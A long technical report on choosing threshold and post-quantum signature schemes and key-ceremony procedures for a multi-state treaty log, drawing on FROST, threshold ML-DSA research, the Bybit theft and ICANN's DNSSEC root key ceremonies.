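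A companion paper, *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025), proved FROST secure against adaptive attackers who corrupt up to half as many parties as the standard proofs allow, under the same assumptions. For a seven-of-ten key, that means three states instead of six. To cover all six, the proof must use a more idealized model of the attacker and assume that a related search problem is hard. The paper showed that this problem is hard for some group sizes without any further assumption.

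The result therefore gives no reason to abandon deployed versions of FROST. States that want a stronger proof could use either of two newer variants, though RFC 9591 covers neither. *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that withstands the full number of adaptive corruptions without relying on the new search problem. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which can also identify a misbehaving signer.

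### How long does signing take?

*Thetacrypt* (2025) measured FROST on rented cloud servers, with one modest processor core for each party. Each signature went through both rounds, with no commitments prepared in advance. The table gives the rate above which delays grew sharply.

| Parties | Signers needed | Signatures per second | Signatures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 64 | 230,400 |
| 31 | 11 | 8 | 28,800 |
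| 127 | 43 | 1 | 3,600 |

Spreading the servers across Frankfurt, Toronto, San Francisco and Sydney made each signature slower but left these rates unchanged. In a longer test, the 31 parties in those cities signed four times a second for five minutes.

A log with hourly checkpoints needs one signature an hour, and a log with a checkpoint every minute needs 60. The group of 31 is a cautious comparison for ten states because it needed 11 signers instead of seven. It still signed hundreds of times faster than a per-minute log requires. The tests used a trusted dealer to create the key, but this should not affect signing speed.

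The time to produce one signature depends mostly on the network. A message and its reply took about a tenth of a second between the distant servers, so two rounds take at least a fifth of a second, and stalling adds to that. Ruffing and colleagues tested ROAST with 100 signers, 67 of whom had to sign, and a coordinator on a different continent from the signers. The 67 honest signers produced a signature within a few seconds even when the other 33 tried to block it.

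Human approval would take much longer than any of this. With a checkpoint every minute, officials in each capital would have to approve 1,440 a day. The signers would therefore have to run the four checks automatically, and people would step in only when a check failed.

### The Bybit theft

Having people approve each signature also protects less than it seems to. On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, including 401,347 ether. The wallet required at least three people to approve a transaction, but the attackers altered what those people saw on their screens (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*), but what they signed gave the thieves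 control of the wallet they were signing for.

The attackers had broken into Safe{Wallet}, the company whose web page the signers used to view and approve transactions. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the break-in to a Safe{Wallet} developer who fell for a trick that compromised his computer. From there the attackers reached the company's cloud account and changed the page's code. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that they removed their changes two minutes after the theft. An investigation by the security firm Sygnia found no sign that Bybit's own systems had been compromised, according to DL News, which saw the report. Sygnia also found no flaw in the program that counted the approvals.

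Each approver had a separate key, but they all relied on the same web page to show them what they were signing. Splitting one key among them would not have prevented the theft, because they would have used their shares in the same way. A treaty would have the same weakness if seven states used one supplier's software to display checkpoints and verify consistency proofs. Anyone who altered that software could get a false checkpoint signed without stealing any shares.

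Each state should therefore write or choose its own checking software and run it on the device that holds its share. The device needs the full checkpoint and the consistency proof, not a hash calculated by another program, because the state can't tell from a hash alone what it is signing. This is easy with FROST because signers process the whole message and a checkpoint is short. Once the coordinator publishes the signature, each state can also compare the signed checkpoint with the one in its records.

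Inspectors could test the arrangement by sending a state a checkpoint whose root doesn't match the log and confirming that the state's signer refuses to sign it. They should test one state at a time, so that a failed test can't produce a valid signature.

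## Choosing a signature algorithm for a long treaty

The seven states in the last example signed their checkpoint with FROST, which produces Schnorr signatures. A dispute over that checkpoint might arise thirty years later, and the signature will convince people only if nobody has learned to forge it by then.

An attacker who breaks the signature algorithm can calculate the treaty's private keys from its published public keys, without stealing any of the seven shares normally needed to sign. The attacker could then sign a false checkpoint dated to the treaty's third year, and governments could disown genuine old checkpoints. Raising the threshold from seven to ten would not prevent this.

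Schnorr and ECDSA signatures are vulnerable to quantum computers. Their security depends on the difficulty of working backwards from gᵃ to a, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do this efficiently. Splitting the key among several signers doesn't help, because a FROST public key and signature have the same form as a single signer's.

The states can protect old records by re-signing the log under a new algorithm. After twenty years, an hourly log has about 175,000 checkpoints, but the states need to renew only the latest one. They verify its signature under the old algorithm, then sign the same size and root under the new one. A forged year-three checkpoint that covered an altered entry would fail the consistency proof against the renewed checkpoint. The log should also contain the old certificates and member lists, so that the new signature covers them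 too. This works only if the hash function stays secure and the states act before anyone breaks the old algorithm, and they may not know how long they have.

### The disclosures of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

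The companies had told the US government first. On December 2, the White House cyber office (ONCD), NSA, and CISA stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. The next day, NIST (2026) gave all organizations similar advice and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement appears to concern separate research that Anthropic published on November 30, not the unpublished findings.

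Outsiders have offered guesses and secondhand reports about which algorithms the findings affect, but no official statement confirms them. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes NSA guidance telling operators to look for several algorithms, including EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this guidance that Ed25519 and other 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Garrett cautions that NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving out Ed25519 doesn't prove that it is weak. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that researchers had broken P-256, another common curve, though cryptographers use "broken" in a technical sense.

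States drafting a new treaty have no reason to risk using Ed25519, because quantum computers would eventually break it. They would also have to give up the FROST standard, which covers only elliptic curves and so has the same weakness.

The way the weaknesses were disclosed should also worry rival states, because one government learned of them before the others. If the ten states had been using an affected algorithm, one of them might have had weeks to work out how to forge the other nine's signatures. The companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so the next discovery could give a different state the advantage.

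### How ML-DSA signs

The leading replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST published as FIPS 204. Its private key consists of two lists of small whole numbers, s₁ and s₂, which range from −4 to 4 in ML-DSA-65. The public key contains a table of random numbers, A, and the value t = As₁ + s₂ modulo 8,380,417. If s₂ were not added, anyone could find s₁ with ordinary algebra. The small errors it introduces make finding s₁ infeasible, as far as anyone knows, even for a quantum computer.

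Signing resembles a Schnorr signature, with an extra test at the end:

1. The signer picks a list of random numbers, y, each between about −524,000 and 524,000. This list is the mask.
2. It calculates Ay, rounds the result, and hashes it with the message to get a challenge, c.
3. It calculates z = y + cs₁.
4. It checks that every number in z is within a fixed limit, and makes a similar check that involves s₂. If either check fails, it throws everything away and starts again with a new mask.

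The limit prevents z from revealing the key. Suppose the mask is a random whole number from −10 to 10 and the secret part, cs₁, is a whole number from −2 to 2. If they add up to 11, the secret part must be 1 or 2, so releasing the result would give information away. Each result from −8 to 8 is equally likely whatever the secret part is, so the signer releases only those.

In ML-DSA-65, the secret part is always between -196 and 196. But z contains 1,280 numbers, and the attempt fails if any of them is over the limit, so it passes this check only about 62% of the time. The second check covers 1,536 numbers and passes about 32% of the time, so roughly one attempt in five succeeds. A single signer just repeats the steps in private until it gets a signature.

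### Why the key is hard to share

Ten states have to find out whether an attempt passed without seeing the values they are checking, so they cannot simply repeat the steps in private. Kao (2026) warns in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* that the second check can reveal cs₂, from which an attacker could recover the key.

Shamir's weights cause another problem because they can be large. When states 1 to 7 sign, their weights are 7, −21, 35, −35, 21, −7 and 1. If state 8 replaces state 7, state 1's weight becomes 48/7. In modular arithmetic, this fraction becomes the number that gives 48 when multiplied by 7, which is 5,986,019 modulo 8,380,417. Multiplying a small mask by such a number can give a result anywhere in the range. If each state masked its part of the signature separately and then applied its weight, as in FROST, the total would practically never pass the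 size check. FROST has no such check, so large weights do no harm there.

According to Kao, older schemes for sharing this type of key drown the large weights in extra noise, which increases the signature from 3.3 to about 17 kilobytes. Another scheme, Ringtail, needs only two rounds but produces 13-kilobyte signatures. Standard ML-DSA verifiers reject signatures from both. A treaty log could handle the larger signatures, but the states would need special software and couldn't rely on NIST's standard.

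### Threshold versions of ML-DSA

Four recent approaches produce standard signatures, but each has a drawback for a group of ten.

Schemes such as Mithril use short shares, which divide the key into pieces that the signers can combine without large weights. One way to do this follows the vault with 210 padlocks. The key would be the sum of 210 short lists, one for each padlock, and each state would hold 84 of them. The number of pieces grows quickly with the size of the group, and adding many short lists produces a longer one. Kao puts the practical limit at a threshold of six.

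**Quorus** runs ML-DSA's checks as a multi-party computation, in which the parties calculate with shared values without revealing them. It takes 16 to 29 rounds and assumes an honest majority. In a group of ten, that means at least six honest states, although a seven-of-ten key should stay safe with only four honest states.

**Shamir nonce DKG**, Kao's own scheme, shares the mask with the same kind of polynomial as the key. Each signer sends yᵢ + csᵢ, where yᵢ and sᵢ are its shares of the mask and of s₁. Someone applies the weights only when combining these values, and the result is y + cs₁, which is small because y and s₁ are both small. The scheme works for any threshold, and Kao tested it with groups up to 32 of 45, but it needs a trusted dealer.

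The scheme has three versions. In the first, a trusted device performs the second check. The second replaces the device with a multi-party computation. It needs at least two honest signers to hide the intermediate values, so six dishonest states could defeat it. In the third, two designated parties perform the check together, and one of them must be honest. Signers can respond within a window of, say, five minutes, which would give officials time to approve. Two rival states could take the designated roles if they could first agree on a dealer.

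*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) moves the second check earlier, before the states have a message. It keeps only masks for which the rounding cannot go wrong, whatever the value of s₂. About 32% of masks qualify. One version then signs in a single round using a trusted enclave (a protected area inside a processor) and allows any threshold.

The other version of TALUS needs no enclave and signs in two rounds, but requires at least 2t − 1 parties. A threshold of seven would therefore need 13 states. Ten states could have seven take part in each signature by setting t to 4, but any four states could then recover the whole key.

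| Scheme | Rounds to sign | Must trust | Seven of ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short shares | 3–6 per attempt | No dealer or device | No, the threshold stops at six |
| Quorus | 16–29 | An honest majority | Not if five or more states are dishonest |
| Shamir nonce DKG with a device | 3, plus 1 in advance | The dealer and the device | Yes |
| Shamir nonce DKG without a device | 5 | The dealer and two honest signers | Not if six states are dishonest |
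| Shamir nonce DKG with two designated parties | 2 | The dealer and one of the two parties | Yes |
| TALUS with an enclave | 1 | The enclave | Yes |
| TALUS without an enclave | 2 | An honest majority | No, it needs 13 states |

None of these schemes gives ten rival states a seven-of-ten key that is safe from six dishonest members unless they trust a dealer or device. With ML-DSA-65, all of them produce signatures of about 3.3 kilobytes. The comparison comes from two papers by one company, Codebat Technologies, which has an interest in how its rivals are judged.

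Speed should not decide the choice of algorithm. Kao measured 5.8 milliseconds for a three-of-five signature in the version with a trusted device and about 22 milliseconds in the other two. Between 21% and 45% of attempts succeeded, so a signature takes a few tries. Kao and Chang report a few milliseconds of calculation for TALUS, excluding network time. Even 29 rounds between distant capitals would take about three seconds, which is negligible for a quarterly ceremony.

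### Signatures that wear out a key

Sharing the mask can also weaken the key slightly with every signature. In both of the company's schemes, the mask is a sum of random numbers from several parties. Such sums cluster around the middle, as the total of seven dice does. Adding cs₁ shifts the cluster slightly, and an attacker who averages enough signatures can measure the shift. Kao and Chang calculate that about 2³⁰ signatures under one ML-DSA-65 key are enough to recover the private key. An hourly log would take over 120,000 years to produce that many. A single key that signs once a minute for each of 1,000 data centers would take about two years.

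Kao's paper instead estimates a loss of less than 0.007 bits of security per signature for groups of this size. Each lost bit halves the attacker's work. By this estimate, a ceremony key that signs 120 certificates in thirty years would lose less than one bit, while a key that signs hourly checkpoints could lose as many as 61 bits in a year.

TALUS has a stricter limit, because moving the second check also makes the signatures leak information about s₂. Kao and Chang require the group to create a new public key after about 16,000 signatures, which is less than two years of hourly signing. Even within that limit, their security estimate relies on a model of the attack, and the security they can prove without that model is well below their target. A ceremony key would never come near the limit, but the scheme is new. The current paper replaces an earlier preprint and discusses concurrent cryptanalysis.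 Quorus avoids this leakage by giving the mask the same uniform distribution as a single signer's, but it needs more rounds.

### Progress of the NIST threshold call

In January 2026, NIST opened a call for threshold schemes, which should eventually give the states better-tested options. Teams must first present a preview, then submit a full package with a specification, an open-source program, test results and notes on patents. By mid-October, NIST had collected 60 previews in three rounds. As of November 20, it had not set a deadline for the packages.

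Three of the previews, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, offer threshold ML-DSA. The teams behind Mithril and TALUS have declared that patents may apply, and ten governments would want to settle that question before depending on either scheme. Another preview, TORTL, covers distributed key generation for both elliptic curves and ML schemes, and might eventually remove the need for a dealer. But a preview is only a first description, so a treaty signed in 2027 could not count on a finished standard.

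### Could ML-DSA fail too?

On November 30, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA. ML-DSA's table A has a repeating pattern that makes it compact and fast, and Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of pattern. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only when the repeating blocks are extremely large. ML-DSA's blocks are fixed at size 256.

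The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the weakest version of ML-DSA. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. The group expects improvements to the attack soon, but nobody knows whether they will affect the real standard. It still advises organizations to keep moving to post-quantum algorithms, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less effort.

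Newer signature designs can fail quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. No production system used HAWK. Despite the attack, a team presented a threshold version of HAWK to NIST that autumn.

### Hash-based signatures

Signatures can also rely on hashes alone. In the simplest form, the signer publishes the hashes of many secret numbers, then signs a message by revealing the numbers that the message selects. A forger would have to find numbers that match the remaining hashes. A treaty log already depends on a secure hash function for its Merkle tree, so this method adds almost no new mathematical assumptions.

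NIST has standardized a hash-based algorithm called SLH-DSA. Its signatures range from about 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is acceptable for hourly checkpoints. Some older hash-based schemes produce smaller signatures, but the signer must keep track of which secret numbers it has used, so restoring an old backup is as dangerous as it is with FROST.

Signing is much harder to split among several parties with hash-based algorithms than with the others. FROST works because adding partial signatures gives a valid signature, but adding two hashes gives nothing useful. Signers would have to compute the hashes jointly in a multi-party computation, or rely on a dealer to prepare material in advance. The previews for the NIST call include two hash-based entries, but neither is ready for a treaty. Haystack is explicitly a threshold scheme, and TALH has a one-person team.

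### Ten separate post-quantum keys

Having each state sign with its own ordinary ML-DSA key avoids all these difficulties. Six dishonest states cannot forge a checkpoint, signing doesn't use up the keys, and a treaty log has plenty of room for the extra data.

To share a single post-quantum ceremony key, the states would currently have to rely on a trusted dealer or a trusted device, or accept a weaker guarantee. They would do better to start with ten separate ceremony keys and let any seven certify the working keys. At ML-DSA's highest security level, the ten public keys take up 26 kilobytes. If the NIST call later produces a sound seven-of-ten scheme, seven states can certify a shared key then. If the states insist on a single public key from the start, an ML-DSA key kept in a guarded device is the more mature choice, though it raises the usual doubts about whoever hosts the device.

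Separate signatures also make it easy to combine two algorithms. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends such hybrids, as well as the highest security level each application can support. Each state could sign every checkpoint with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and verifiers would require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both a lattice-based scheme and a hash-based one. With the compact form of SLH-DSA at its highest level, seven pairs of signatures take 241 kilobytes, or about 2.1 gigabytes a year for an hourly log. A state that distrusts American standards could add a third signature with its own algorithm. This can't weaken the other two as long as verifiers still require them. Combining hybrid signatures with a seven-of-ten rule for a treaty log is an inference from general cryptographic advice, not a published AI treaty proposal.

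The states should install both algorithms in every verifier from the beginning. NSA warns that keys and algorithms built into hardware may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, and monitoring equipment could sit sealed in a data center for years. A device that supports only one algorithm cannot safely accept a replacement after someone breaks that algorithm, because the attacker could forge the signature on the instruction to switch.

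## Running a key ceremony on the DNSSEC root model

Whichever algorithm the ten states choose, their delegates have to meet a few times a year to use the ceremony key. The best-documented model for such a meeting comes from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN has held 63 ceremonies for the DNSSEC root key since 2010.

### What the root key signs

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so a computer looking up a name can tell whether someone altered the answer in transit. The signatures form a chain that begins at the root zone, a file with an entry for every top-level domain, such as .org or .jp. An entry can include a hash of the domain's key, and that key authenticates the names below the domain.

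ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) divides control of the root zone's keys between two organizations. Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone every day with a zone signing key, which it replaces every quarter. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, holds the key signing key (KSK) and uses it only to sign the short list of keys that are valid for the root zone. In the treaty's terms, the zone signing key is the working key and the KSK is the ceremony key. Nobody who helps control one key may help control the other.

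Software that checks DNSSEC signatures starts from the public KSK. Anyone who controlled the private KSK could therefore certify a false working key and sign false answers for any domain. The ceremonies let outsiders see that nobody is doing this. They also give some of the control to "trusted community representatives", people from the internet's technical community who are not affiliated with ICANN or Verisign.

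### What each participant holds

IANA has two ceremony sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. The table shows the roles in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) and the number of people required at a signing ceremony.

| Role | What the person holds | Number required |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The guard key, one of two keys needed to open any deposit box | 1 |
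| Internal witness | Door access only; observes and attests to each step | 2 |
| Safe controller 1 | The combination of the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs and key backups | 1 |
| Safe controller 2 | The combination of the credentials safe, which contains the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Crypto officer | The other key to one deposit box, which contains that officer's HSM credentials | 3 of 7 |
| System administrator | The codes for programming the door and alarm systems | 1 |
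| Recovery key share holder | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | 0 |
| External witness | Nothing | 0 |

The crypto officers and recovery key share holders are the community representatives. Each site has its own seven officers, while one group of seven share holders serves both sites.

An officer takes home only the metal key to a deposit box. The credentials, such as smart cards, stay in the box, so all seven officers together could not sign anything outside the building. The cards' PIN adds no protection, because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card and publishes it. Staff can force a box open in a witnessed ceremony if its key is unavailable, which also limits the officers' power.

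ICANN designed these roles to make collusion unlikely. If each trusted person has a 5% chance of being dishonest, ICANN estimates a less than one in a million chance that enough of them would be dishonest to misuse the key. With two people in each staff role and seven officers, the chance is about one in three million. Most of this protection comes from the staff roles. If ICANN's staff all followed the same instruction to cheat, misusing the key would require only three dishonest officers, and the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about one in 270.

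If seven of ten delegates had to take part instead, the chance would be about one in 12 million, even if every staff member cheated. But both figures assume independent decisions, and allied states would not decide independently.

### The ceremony of November 12, 2026

The most recent ceremony, in Culpeper, signed the keys for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the script annotated by the participants and timestamped logs that show when the main steps began. The sequence below combines those times with the steps that IANA's procedure and practice statement require.

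1. **Entry.** Participants checked in from 11:30 a.m. for a 1 p.m. start. Staff pass through the outer doors with two-factor authentication and escort everyone else. Nobody may enter or stay in the ceremony room without a second authorized person. The two safes are in a cage that opens only from this room, and only for the administrator and an internal witness together.
2. **Safes.** Safe controller 1 opens the equipment safe, and safe controller 2 opens the credentials safe. Each officer then opens a deposit box together with the administrator, using one key each.
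3. **Bags.** The HSM and the officers' credentials come out in tamper-evident bags, which show damage if anyone has opened them. Each bag has a serial number, so participants can confirm that it is the one sealed at the previous ceremony.
4. **Waking the HSM.** The administrator sets the signing computer's clock by hand, because the computer has no network connection. Three officers' credentials go into the HSM one at a time. In November, the HSM's log began at 1:51 p.m.
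5. **Comparing hashes.** The administrator loads Verisign's request from a portable drive and calculates its hash. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash of the original, either in person or over a speakerphone. The procedure also allows an automatic check that the request follows from the previous one.
6. **Signing.** The first signing run started at 2:25 p.m. and the fourth at 2:39 p.m. The administrator copies the results to a portable drive for Verisign.
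7. **Shutdown.** Officers can deactivate the HSM with three credentials, preferably ones that did not activate it, which also tests more of the cards. Participants seal the equipment in signed bags, and the safe controllers lock it away.
8. **Publication.** IANA streamed the ceremony live. It later published footage from three cameras, the annotated script, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash.

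IANA publishes ceremony materials quickly. Its cryptographic key manager announced the full materials from the February 11, 2026 ceremony eight days later (Foley, 2026). IANA keeps the audit records on site for at least a year, then archives them for at least ten more years.

The four signing runs in November prepared for different outcomes of a root key change already under way. One version of the keys would advance the change, one would keep it at the same stage, and two would reverse it. If something had gone wrong during the quarter, Verisign could have switched versions without waiting for another ceremony. ICANN says a change can be postponed or reversed until the old key is revoked.

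A treaty could prepare alternatives in the same way, for example when a state is about to leave. But every unused version would still have a valid signature, so if one certificate listed the departing state's working key and another didn't, someone with both could present whichever suited them. The states would have to lock the unused certificate away and destroy it in front of witnesses.

### Two quorums for two different keys

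The three officers' credentials unlock the HSM, which contains the complete private KSK and computes the signature by itself. Because the key is not split among the officers, this is not a threshold signature, and the safes, cameras and bags are as important as the quorum.

The second quorum protects the backups. IANA keeps encrypted copies of the KSK in case the HSMs fail. The key that encrypts those copies is itself split into shares, and five of the seven recovery key share holders must cooperate to restore it. The older HSMs use a "storage master key" for this, and the newer ones use a "domain key". The policy also gives the domain key's shares to outsiders.

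| | Crypto officers | Recovery key share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Activate an HSM to sign | Restore the key that protects backups |
| Quorum | 3 of 7 at each site | 5 of 7 for both sites |
| How often they act | Every ceremony | Only for recovery or replacing the shares |
| Absences that block them | 5 | 3 |
| What they still need | The HSM and the staff who control access to it | An encrypted backup from the equipment safe |

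Five share holders who met in secret would have nothing to decrypt, because the backups stay in the equipment safe. The higher quorum for recovery also makes sense because the shares are spread around the world for years, without cameras or guards provided by IANA. A treaty with a guarded key would need to set quorums for both signing and recovery, since a seven-of-ten rule for signing offers little protection if three people can restore the key from a backup.

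### Moving backups and checking shares

When IANA generates a KSK, it makes two encrypted backups for each site, including the site where it generated the key. The older HSMs back up to smart cards and the newer ones to backup HSMs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) lists introducing a backup HSM in El Segundo among that ceremony's tasks.

Staff in trusted roles carry the backups to the other site. All the couriers initial every package, and they should travel separately. At the destination they check that the bags are intact. If the shares of a temporary encryption key must also travel, IANA divides them among several couriers so that no single courier can reassemble the key.

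If anyone loses track of a backup in transit, IANA must treat the new key as compromised and never use it. A new key can't enter service until its backups have reached every site, so nothing depends on it yet and discarding it only means holding another ceremony. A treaty should do the same and require that a new ceremony key be published only after its backups have arrived.

The recovery key share holders keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places. Once a year, each must prove to IANA that they still have their share. This check can reveal a missing share while at least five remain, but seeing a sealed bag doesn't confirm that the smart card inside still works.

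An accounting firm also audits the whole operation every year. The firm must be independent of ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's auditor, and its staff can't take part in controlling the key. IANA (2026) reported that the audit for the year to November 30, 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions. That is good evidence that IANA follows its own rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules would stop a hostile government, and the audited organization pays for the audit.

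### Signatures that expire

Verisign prepares each request a month or two before the ceremony, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The request divides the quarter into nine ten-day slots, with a list of keys for each. IANA signs all nine lists at the ceremony. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next one.

No signature may expire more than 180 days after the ceremony. For the first quarter of 2027, the ninth slot starts on March 22, and its signature expires around April 12, 151 days after the November ceremony. If the participants signed something they shouldn't have, that signature would normally expire within six months.

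As with the DNSSEC root, treaty states could sign nine short-lived certificates at each quarterly ceremony instead of one long-lived certificate. They would release each certificate only when its slot began. If they discovered that someone had stolen enough working keys to forge checkpoints, they could withhold the remaining certificates, and within 21 days the thief could no longer sign new checkpoints. ICANN treats signatures for future slots as confidential, although Verisign receives the whole quarter's set in advance.

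Expiry protects old records less well than DNS data. Nobody needs to verify last year's answer about a domain name, but inspectors may need to verify a ten-year-old checkpoint whose certificate has since expired. Someone who stole old working keys could backdate a false checkpoint, so inspectors should also ask for a consistency proof linking the old checkpoint to a recent one.

### How IANA replaced the root key

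Replacing the KSK is harder than using it, because software all over the world has the public key installed. IANA first replaced it in October 2018, a year later than planned. Wessels and Arends (2026) explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that puzzling data had raised doubts about how many systems were ready. IANA had intended to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies.

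In April 2023, IANA generated a successor, KSK-2023. IANA never used this key because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs that held it, and the key would have outlived them. IANA switched to another manufacturer's HSM and generated a new key, KSK-2024, on April 26, 2024. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) names the HSM for this key as the Thales Luna G7.

In March 2024, IANA revised its security policy, which had covered only the older HSMs, to include the Luna. The policy now requires either level 4, the top rating, under the older version of the FIPS 140 standard or level 3 under the newer one. Level 3 may be enough for a device in IANA's own building, but states that suspect the host of tampering should insist on level 4.

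On January 11, 2025, IANA published KSK-2024 in the root zone, signed by the old key. Much DNSSEC software checks the root zone for new keys and trusts one only after observing it there for 30 days, which leaves time to notice a false key. IANA kept KSK-2024 on standby for 21 months, which it said would give the new key ample opportunity to spread. The standby key would also have been ready if the old one had failed early.

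Some DNS resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, report which root keys they trust. After about 500 days, more than 95% of those reporting trusted KSK-2024. About 3.5% still trusted the original key from 2010, which IANA revoked in 2019.

At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), on August 12, 2026, participants in El Segundo signed the keys for the quarter of the switch, again in four versions. They also destroyed two old HSMs, and IANA published a certificate of destruction. KSK-2024 took over on October 11, at the start of the quarter's second slot. This was only the second such switch since 2010, although *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) had described it to network operators as routine.

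Four days later, ICANN reported that the switch had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, found isolated failures but no major outage in the first days. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered. A router owner said the device's firmware recognized only the old key.

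IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key to be revoked on January 11, 2027 and removed on March 22. The next key is due to be generated in 2027 and to use ECDSA instead of RSA. A treaty should not copy this choice, because ECDSA is vulnerable to quantum computers.

A treaty key would have far fewer verifiers, so the states could list them all and test each one with the new key before the switch, which nobody can do for the internet. But a sealed monitoring device with outdated firmware would fail just as the router did and reject genuine checkpoints. The long standby period is therefore worth copying. KSK-2024 took almost two and a half years from generation to first use, so the states should begin planning the second key soon after they start using the first.

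### A checklist for a treaty key

The checklist below applies IANA's practice to a guarded key controlled by seven of ten states. Items marked "DNSSEC" come from the root key ceremonies, and items marked "Added" are changes or extra steps. The additions are inferences from earlier parts of the design, and no published AI treaty proposal contains this checklist.

If the states used ten separate ceremony keys instead, each delegation would bring its own HSM and look after its own credentials and backups. The steps for checking, signing and publishing would stay the same.

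Two of the additions guard against a secret extra signature. During a ceremony, the HSM could sign a certificate for an attacker's working keys without the delegates seeing it. Comparing the number of signatures in the HSM's log with the number in the script would reveal this if the log is accurate. Entering every certificate in the treaty log would also let verifiers reject any certificate that isn't there.

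| Stage | Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Hold the ceremony at least 33 days before the new quarter, and keep the next day free as a reserve | DNSSEC |
| Preparation | Publish the script, the signing software and its hash | DNSSEC |
| Preparation | Give every state 30 days to test the software before the ceremony | Added |
| Entry | Let nobody enter or stay in the ceremony room alone | DNSSEC |
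| Entry | Give the combinations of the two safes to different people | DNSSEC |
| Equipment | Check the seals and serial numbers of all bags before opening them | DNSSEC |
| Equipment | Keep the signing computer off every network | DNSSEC |
| Activation | Require credentials from seven of ten delegates | Added; the root key needs three of seven |
| Checking | Have the sender of the request confirm its hash in person or by phone | DNSSEC |
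| Checking | Have each delegate compare the hash with one received from their own capital | Added |
| Signing | Sign nine short, overlapping certificates for the quarter | DNSSEC |
| Signing | When a key is about to change, also sign versions that delay or reverse the change | DNSSEC |
| Signing | Verify every certificate on the delegates' own devices before shutting down the HSM | Added |
| Signing | Compare the number of signatures in the HSM's log with the script | Added |
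| Closing | Seal and sign new bags, then lock them in the safes | DNSSEC |
| Closing | Destroy unused certificates in front of witnesses once the change is complete | Added |
| Publication | Publish the annotated script, logs and video | DNSSEC |
| Publication | Enter every certificate in the treaty log when its slot begins | Added |
| Backups | Keep encrypted copies at a second site, and discard a new key if a courier loses track of one | DNSSEC |
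| Backups | Require at least seven of ten share holders to restore a backup | Added; the root key needs five of seven |
| Backups | Have every share holder prove possession once a year | DNSSEC |
| Audit | Commission an independent audit every year | DNSSEC |
| Audit | Have the states choose and pay the auditor jointly | Added |
| Replacement | Publish a new ceremony key about two years before using it | DNSSEC |
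| Replacement | Test every verifier with the new key before the switch | Added |

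## Adapting the ceremony to states that distrust one another

The root key ceremonies work because most people trust ICANN to follow its own rules. The ten states would not trust whichever of them hosted a ceremony to do the same. Before they copy the model, they need to know which of its safeguards would still work if the host were dishonest.

### How IANA can sign without its officers

Both of IANA's ceremony sites are in the United States. The crypto officers' cards stay there in IANA's safe, and the cards' PIN is public. The officers' metal keys open the deposit boxes, but the boxes can also be drilled open.

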